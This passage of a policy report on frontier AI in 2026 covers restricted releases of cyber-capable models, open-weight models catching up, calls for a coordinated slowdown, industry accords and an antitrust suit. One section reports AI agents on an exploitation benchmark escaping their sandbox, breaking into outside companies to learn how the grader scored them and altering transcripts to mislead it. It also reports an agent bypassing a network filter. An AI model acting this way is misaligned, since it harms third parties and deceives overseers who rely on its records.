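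| Basis for the estimate | Lag | Expected match |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Up to 7 months | By November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| Barry, cyber skills | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |

Anthropic expected a longer wait, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or by sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

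The first partial match came in July, when a joint team from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to release its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average.

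Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. So less than four months after Glasswing began, defenders were losing their head start against attacks on the weakest networks, though they still had an advantage on harder networks. Four closed models already on public sale had also completed the simulated attack, but only in tests with their safeguards switched off.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If open-weight models matched the Claude models in skill, attacks would also become affordable to more people.

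If all the companies that keep their models closed had agreed to restrict cyber functions, none of them could have ended the head start early. But the agreement would have stopped being useful once a company outside it released a comparable open-weight model, which leaves a window of four to seven months. Maintainers patching 100 flaws a month would repair 400 to 700 in that time. Paying for more repairs would probably have protected the public better than a longer joint delay.

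### GPT-6 Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and soon afterwards to paying customers, according to its launch announcement. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full hacking functions, which had put the model at OpenAI's Critical level, to a small group of testers.

AISI later tested what models could do without those refusals. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months building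 the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

The network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027.

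Selling a restricted version widely is safe only if the safeguards hold. A customer who gets around them can use the cyber skills that AISI measured, and many more people can try than under Glasswing, which was limited to partners Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. It launched Fable 5 later that month, so either its safeguards improved quickly or it accepted weaker ones than it had said it needed.

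GPT-6.1 Astra posed a different danger. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report that drew on the Wall Street Journal. Limiting access to trustworthy customers does little about this danger, since they may also be unable to control the model.

OpenAI also made this decision alone. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 but kept developing models, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. Customers did not get whatever GPT-6.1 would have added, while OpenAI's internal capability continued to grow.

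### What three months cost excluded users

A survey of how much money people would want for giving up generative AI altogether would overstate what they lose when a new model's release is delayed, because they can still use the older one.

Suppose 10 million people would each get the $30 monthly surplus from the first section's example. The table shows what they lose if the developer withholds all or part of that surplus for three months. All of these values are assumptions.

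| What the developer withholds | Monthly loss per user | Total loss over three months |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, when the older one gives a surplus of $10 | $20 | $600 million |
| The whole model, when the older one gives a surplus of $25 | $5 | $150 million |
| Functions that account for 5% of the new model's surplus | $1.50 | $45 million |

The second row is more realistic than the first if developers release improved models every few months. There is a little evidence that the loss in the third row could be small for most people. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a test of scientific research, the public version of the model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%, and the restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But this is one test by the company that sells both versions, and it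 doesn't cover the people who lose most, such as security researchers who may want the new model mainly for the functions that the developer has blocked.

Anthropic suggests that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate. If that is roughly right, a delay that costs users $150 million would pay for itself by preventing 0.03% of one year's losses. A delay that costs $600 million, as in the first row, would need to prevent only 0.12%.

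Those percentages are small, but a delay has to prevent attacks, and postponing them by three months achieves much less. Prevention depends on the repairs and other defences that people complete during the delay, and on what else attackers can use. By December, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post, so the leading developers' restraint had not kept useful tools away from attackers.

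Withholding the whole model (second row) costs users $105 million more than blocking only its dangerous functions (third row), so blocking is the better choice whenever the safeguards work. When they don't, withholding the model provides protection that blocking cannot.

### What the developers, their rivals and the partners gained

Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview to the general public. It earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a delay of several months can use up much of a model's commercial life. The credits it gave partners were worth $100 million at list price but cost Anthropic less, and some partners will have become paying customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether these gains covered the lost sales.

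Judging by its prices, Anthropic does not appear to have restricted access in order to charge more. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview, and more organisations can now use it. The newer model may cost less to run, but a seller that profited from scarcity would have had little reason to cut the price so far while admitting more customers.

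AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but the slow repairs and inconsistent records gave critics such as Schneier grounds to distrust the company.

Limited release gave rivals time to catch up and a sales argument. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's own test results, which nobody had independently verified. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at identifying vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Another Chinese company, 360, had already advertised a system as equivalent to Mythos in June.

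Z.ai also copied part of what Anthropic had done, without any agreement between the two companies. It postponed the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks to complete security assessments, gave selected partners access first and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The delay was short, about as long as maintainers take to patch one serious flaw. Critics also doubt that Z.ai can enforce its safeguards once people have downloaded the model.

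The admitted partners have the clearest gains. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Partners also had months to fix their products before most competitors could check theirs with the same model.

### Whether Glasswing is a privileged club

According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that the Glasswing project might breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The analysis also argued that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

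The economic objection does not depend on whether a court would agree. Members received a tool that their competitors could not buy, and many of them were already among the largest companies in their industries. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase competes with banks that were not on the launch list. Amazon, whose cloud business was a launch partner, owns a stake in Anthropic.

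Anthropic also competes with some of the companies that need its permission to use Mythos 5.2. It sells Claude Security, which now runs on that model. A small security firm that wants the model for its own product has to apply to Anthropic, which decides both how dangerous the model is and who can safely have it.

Anthropic's defence rests on who uses the partners' software. It estimates that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such an organisation repairs its code, it protects its customers and often its competitors, none of whom need access to Mythos. Every company that installs an update from a Linux Foundation project, for example, gets its fixes. These wider benefits are a good reason to start with widely used software, and any list drawn up that way will include the largest companies.

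The accusation of exaggeration is weak in this case, because AISI found one of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever measured. That finding supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model but does not show that it chose the right members. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 members at the time were at most about 0.1% of that number.

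The case for limiting access also weakens as open-weight models catch up. In April, the limits kept a rare skill from attackers, but once attackers can download a similar model, the main effect is that excluded defenders can't use the better one. In July, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

Opening the programme to applications in October partly addressed this objection. At the launch, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like this one. If that body also chose the members using published criteria, a security firm would no longer have to ask a competitor for access.

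## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development together, and the bodies planned since

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026 without an agreement between them. In the same months, their leaders began to argue that the whole industry should slow down together. By early December, developers had signed two joint texts, helped draft a third and begun planning a standards body of their own. None of the four sets a release date or limits the speed of development.

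### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, its internal benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that the AI agents taking the test communicated through a software repository shared by their separate test environments. They reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios. In an August investigation, METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

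The break-ins were a way to score higher on the test. The American Conservative writes that the agents expected to find answers on Hugging Face, while METR concluded that they attacked mainly to work out how the grading program scored them. The agents also altered transcripts of their activity to mislead the grader.

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and an August report by Axios, the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

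The 11-day pause in September followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

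OpenAI bore the cost of both pauses alone, while its rivals could learn from the failures for nothing.

### What the employees asked for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

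The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

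OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi. Their endorsement committed them to little, because the letter called on a government to make a slowdown possible and left open whether anyone should slow down.

### Amodei's three steps

Before the July incident, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. In June, Felstead (2026) asked in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* whether antitrust law would prevent one. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin.

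He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was his fear that stronger agents would repeat the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

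Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them longer. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research. Training would continue under his plan, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

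| Step | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each developer | Give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices, examine training and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | The US and other democratic governments | Seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them |

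Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, developers can sustain a slowdown more easily if they notice a breach sooner. But evaluators can verify a joint limit only after developers agree on one.

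Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wants an antitrust waiver that would let developers agree on limits to the rate of progress. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not need the proposed waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead.

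Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were describing different kinds of agreement. Companies can compare testing methods without limiting what any of them sells, whereas a limit on progress would directly restrict competition on capability. The companies have since worked on shared standards but have not announced a shared limit on the speed of development. A lawsuit over the slowdown, *Buist v. Anthropic*, raises the question of what they may lawfully agree to.

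### How much time a lead over China can buy

Amodei wants American developers to slow down without giving up the country's lead in AI. According to The New Indian Express, he calls in his essay for chip export controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. The newspaper sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

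The two requests are easier to reconcile if the purpose is to delay the arrival of a dangerous capability anywhere in the world. Suppose the leading developers would reach such a capability in 12 months at full speed, and a company outside the agreement is six months behind them and never slows down.

| Speed of the leading developers | They reach the capability after | The outsider reaches it after | Time the slowdown gains |
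|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 months | 18 months | None |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 18 months | 4 months |
| Two thirds | 18 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Half | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months |

The leaders can gain at most six months by slowing down, because the outsider trails them by only that much. If they slow to half speed, the outsider reaches the capability first, without having agreed to any precautions. With a lead of 18 months, half speed would gain a full year.

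The leading open-weight models, which mostly come from Chinese companies, trailed closed models by roughly four to seven months in 2026 measurements, well short of the year or two Amodei wants to gain. American companies might be able to slow down for longer than that gap suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Even so, a slowdown among American companies alone probably could not gain a year or two unless the United States extended its lead or China slowed down too.

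Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express doubts that the more ambitious levels are possible. It compares his plan with a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. On this view, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with China would do more good than export controls, yet Amodei devotes one sentence to sharing evidence and three paragraphs to chips.

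Verification would also be difficult. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei takes the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference at an American company, but China would also have to admit evaluators whom the United States trusted.

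### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Within two days of the essay, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly supported it, though not all made commitments. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, as ANI reported in September. Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis, who had proposed an industry-funded testing body in July, supported the call for a slowdown.

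Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that on 23 September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and called for national and international standards. He had gone further than Musk or Hassabis, but rivals cannot check a general promise to slow down, and none of the three had accepted a particular limit on training.

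### The case against slowing down together

Donald Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". If that were true, even a small chance of losing the race would be a strong reason not to slow down. In the KU Leuven model, a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement. But a country that finishes first may not get that advantage if it loses control of its AI, so the advantage of winning is not enough on its own to decide whether to slow down.

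Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. By this reasoning, the leading developers want rules because they expect to do well under them.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the predictions of disaster irresponsible and "not grounded on science". At a meeting that King Charles III held in September, he argued that each company is responsible for releasing its own products safely and opposed a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Days later he said that if AI companies cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". That severe penalty would not help a careful company while a rival cuts corners on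 safety undetected. Huang also has a financial interest in opposing a pause, since slower development might reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI partly support him, since they show that companies sometimes hold back alone. But all of these delays were short, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would hold back alone for a year.

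Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to the largest companies writing the rules. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which governments and smaller developers also helped shape.

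The American Conservative makes the cartel argument in more detail. Like David Sacks, it argues that the costs of regulation would be harder on new companies than on established ones. It adds that rules could also burden open-source models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If every developer had to spend the same $200 million a year, evaluation would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 20% for one earning $1 billion. A smaller developer with fewer models would presumably need less evaluation, so the actual gap should be narrower. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would narrow it further.

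In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown could protect the company in front. But Anthropic also delayed its own next training run by six weeks, which is some evidence of sincerity because it gave rivals time to catch up.

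China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is partly accurate, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips. That aim also makes his third step harder, because he is asking the Chinese government to accept limits while he supports a policy meant to keep its companies behind.

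Other critics think the proposal is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety encourages other developers to race, which is not worth it if the resulting safety standards are still inadequate. Zvi adds that a company could set an example on safety from second place.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control. Each will monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then make its own assessment, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

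The accord is voluntary. It does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Reuters reported that the companies later agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee review compliance.

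The accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to Huang's position and very different from a common limit on progress. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and sounding optimistic.

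Amodei has said that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the similarity is limited. An auditor who visits to check whether controls are working may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The auditor's findings also go to the company's board, so rivals could not use them to check whether the company was keeping its promises.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. As with the carmakers, the effect will depend partly on whether they discuss testing methods or their plans for future models.

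### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own. It grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they then went ahead without it and hoped to launch the safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents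 and certifying outside auditors.

The planned AI authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. The AI authority would have no government above it, and its founders have not said what powers it would have, so a developer that disliked a test result might leave.

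Common tests would still be useful because developers currently apply different thresholds. A certification scheme might also make auditors less dependent on any single client, but they would still depend on the industry if the largest developers paid for the authority.

If members had to pass a test before releasing a model, the authority would set a safety standard and leave release dates to each company. Smaller companies would need access to the same test on the same terms.

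### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris call on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The call remained open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

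The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

These commitments address a weakness of the White House accord. A developer could compare published results with its own, and companies could warn each other directly about serious incidents. But the duty to support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories have so far agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak. The call contains no shared limits on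 risk, and the French government's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The Dumfries House Principles are even more general. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them on 4 December after confidential discussions that began at the King's September meeting. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but no company formally signed the principles. The foundation explains in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system.

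The ten principles describe prudence at the frontier as common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They also hold developers and deployers jointly responsible for foreseeable harms, in proportion to their role, and call for international agreement on limits for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed them, saying that safety should set "the pace of progress". Nobody has defined how much safety would justify a given amount of progress, so a developer could endorse the principle without changing its plans.

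| | Developers involved | Subject | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI; also Nvidia | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | Not yet set out |
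| Paris call | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller companies | Common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | None | None specified |
| Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others, without signing | Human values and responsibilities | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are involved in all four arrangements. Meta and SpaceXAI have signed only the accord, and no Chinese developer has signed the accord or the Paris call. All participants remain free to compete on capability, price and release dates, so none of these arrangements is semicollusion on timing or pace. If the planned authority introduces common tests and developers follow them, that would be coordination on a safety standard.

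### What developers did after September

Developers combined restraint with new models in the months after the essay.

| Developer | What it held back | What it released or continued to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The start of its next pre-training run, from November to January | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and later Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | Training and testing for 11 days; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI had tested by 1 December |
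| Google | General access to Gemini 4 Argon when it was announced | Gemini 4 Argon for a restricted group, from 30 September |

The dates for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon come from September reports by Reuters and 9to5Google. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The launch conflicts less with that call than the timing suggests, because pacing concerns the development of stronger models, and Anthropic had already built this one. Still, customers saw little sign of restraint. The delay to pre-training is a better test of Anthropic's intentions, but customers will not see its effect on the models they can buy until well into 2027.

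Embedded evaluators are partly in place. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to internal systems, and one of them can examine some unreleased models. The clearest commitment from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI is to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, under the accord.

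The American Conservative questions whether such evaluators are independent, citing Accenture's fee and what it sees as links between METR's funding and people at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. An evaluator that depends on a large contract does have a reason to avoid offending its client, whatever its staff intend. Publishing the findings, or letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, would reduce the problem.

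Amodei now wants legislation to cover what the voluntary texts leave out. His November essay proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A law could bind the companies that have signed the fewest voluntary texts, but only within the country that passed it.

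The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Freedom Bunker. If open-weight models continue to trail leading developers' models by four to seven months, anyone will by then be able to download a model equivalent to one those developers had in the spring or early summer of 2027.

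## The lawsuit over the slowdown, and what antitrust law lets rivals agree

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a joint slowdown, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their models more slowly. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and its allegations are unproven. The law it relies on would also apply to an agreement on release dates or safety standards.

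### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The plaintiffs ask for three times their losses and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

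Price-fixing suits usually depend on evidence of secret meetings, but these plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

| Date in 2026 | What the plaintiffs cite | Its role in their case |
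|---|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign the statement about competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" | Start of the coordination |
| From July | Company representatives meet regularly in a working group | Private talks behind the public statements |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay calls for limits on the rate of progress | Offer |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly support the essay | Acceptance |
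| 14 September | Altman says that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | Confirmation |
| 15 September | Lehane says OpenAI has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs treat this reply as proof of intent. The waiver request is weak evidence on its own, since people who ask for permission have often not yet acted. Altman's reply would be more damaging if the companies then discussed the limits for which Amodei wanted the waiver, but "providing this confidence" could also mean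 hiring evaluators.

The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety. They argue, however, that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They call the joint plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They do not object to one company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026).

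### Agreement or parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not break it, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. Although one chief executive had said publicly that competing in a neighbour's territory would not be right, the Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay out.

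However, a court can find an agreement without a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, and each could see that the others had received it. The distributors then did what the chain asked. The Court inferred that they had agreed with one another, though there was no evidence that they had met.

As with that letter, every rival knew that the others had read Amodei's essay. But the letter set out specific terms, while the essay named no speed limit or date. Altman's post committed OpenAI only to embedded evaluators, which a company can invite in on its own. The public statements are good evidence that the companies' leaders wanted to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how much anyone would slow. The working group's discussions could matter more than anything the leaders posted.

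The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. The joint work Lehane described involved the other three companies, so the claim against SpaceXAI depends more on Musk's words "Dario is right".

Courts also ask whether a company's conduct would have made sense without an agreement. The industry's own argument for coordination helps the plaintiffs here. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a developer acting alone never waits, and the July statement described similar pressure. If that is accurate, a developer that slows down probably expects its rivals to slow down too. The companies can answer that they had other reasons, such as the agent's escape that preceded OpenAI's September pause. They can also point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, which does not look like a joint slowdown in releases.

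A company can also break the law by proposing an agreement that nobody accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts whose chief executive had told its only rival, on a call with investors, how they could end a price war. Private plaintiffs cannot bring such cases. A safety policy that promises a delay if competitors delay too could raise a similar concern, particularly if the company words it as an offer to them.

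### How slower progress could harm a subscriber

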